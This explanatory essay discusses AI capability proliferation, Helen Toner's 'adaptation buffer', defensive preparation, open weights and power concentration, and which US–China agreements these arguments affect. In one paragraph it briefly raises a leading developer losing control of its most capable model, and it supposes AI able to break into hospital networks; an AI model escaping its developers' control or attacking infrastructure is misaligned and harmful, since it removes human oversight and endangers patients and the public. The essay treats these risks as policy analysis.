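Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when researchers can clearly see the capability coming. Suppose they realise in January that AI will soon be able to break into most hospital networks. A closed model can do it by July, and an open-weight model the following January. Hospitals then have a year to prepare. Better forecasts could give them an earlier start, and a 12-month delay in publishing the open model would double their time. Toner supports limited delays of this kind. She suggests preparations such as helping infrastructure operators improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and developing vaccines that work against many strains of flu.

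Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks harmless uses along with harmful ones. But they present preparation as an addition to restrictions, not a replacement.

Leading developers could help with defence because their models keep improving while others catch up. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the best models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the leaders' models stopped improving, their larger stocks of chips would let them run more copies for defence. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes AI that learns what normal activity looks like, then detects and contains anything unusual.

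Software security offers some encouragement about the spread of AI capability. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that, for years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download many of these tools, but they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems.

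### When preparation is not enough

A year is a short time to secure every hospital or develop a vaccine. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare.

Biology may be harder to defend than software. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes much longer to test, make and distribute. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some dangerous biological tools may not need a large computer. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. A small laboratory could therefore build a dangerous tool before any leading company had seen the danger coming. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that attackers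 would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can restrict these directly. Such restrictions should stop many amateurs but would do less against a well-funded group with trained biologists.

These defences would do little if a leading developer lost control of its most capable model, because nobody would have a better model to use against it. Toner says her argument does not cover this risk. She thinks export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit who can build the huge clusters that frontier training needs.

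Her uranium example still applies to a training cap that lasts for years, because the forbidden level would keep getting cheaper to reach. A cap could allow time for research on controlling AI, but it would be a poor permanent solution.

### The danger of leaving AI to a few

Restrictions can also concentrate power. A government with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to watch its opponents at home or to coerce other countries, and a company with such access could dictate terms to its customers. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that seriously trying to stop AI from spreading would require governments to license models and restrict open weights. As training got cheaper, governments would demand more control over what people may build and publish. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. It later relented, and encryption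 became the basis of online banking.

Many supporters of open weights see wide access as a safeguard against such abuses. Independent researchers can examine a published model, and no government or company can switch it off. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American companies publish capable models on a regular schedule in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. The plan is meant to increase competition and reduce dependence on Chinese models. But even this plan limits release, because the companies would publish only models that had passed an independent risk evaluation.

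Open weights are only a partial check on power. A company with a million chips can run far more copies of a published model than a university can, and it may have a better model that it hasn't published.

A training cap that applied equally to everyone could reduce concentration, because the leaders would have to stop while others caught up. The objection is stronger against an agreement that let a few members train models forbidden to everyone else. Under either agreement, though, somebody would need the power to inspect data centres and cut off chip supplies, and could abuse that power.

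### Which agreements the two challenges affect

The parity argument applies mainly to limits on development, because these require the leader to give up further progress. If it is right, the United States and China will find a cap easier to accept when neither expects to pull far ahead. Preparation could replace a cap meant only to prevent misuse, at least where defenders can act quickly, but not one meant to prevent loss of control.

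*Limits on release* depend less on parity, since a published model can help terrorists attack either country. Toner's argument counts against a permanent ban on publishing models with a given skill, but it supports a temporary delay, as long as governments use the time. For example, a treaty could delay the release of the weights of a model with new hacking skills for a year while software companies use the model to fix their products.

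*Rules on use* can work between countries with unequal AI capabilities. In November 2024, while the United States was ahead in AI, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up a model, and the spread of AI doesn't make their promise pointless, because the promise concerns what each government does with its own weapons. A ban on AI-assisted terrorism would instead depend on police work and on the defences Toner recommends, because terrorists would not be parties to it.

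*Sharing incident reports* benefits most from including more countries, because a new kind of attack could appear anywhere and an early warning helps everyone else prepare. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that a hotline between two capitals suits AI less well than nuclear arsenals, which belong to a few states and stay in known places. By several accounts, the channel Washington and Beijing discussed in September 2026 was only an open line between the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, with no permanent technical staff.
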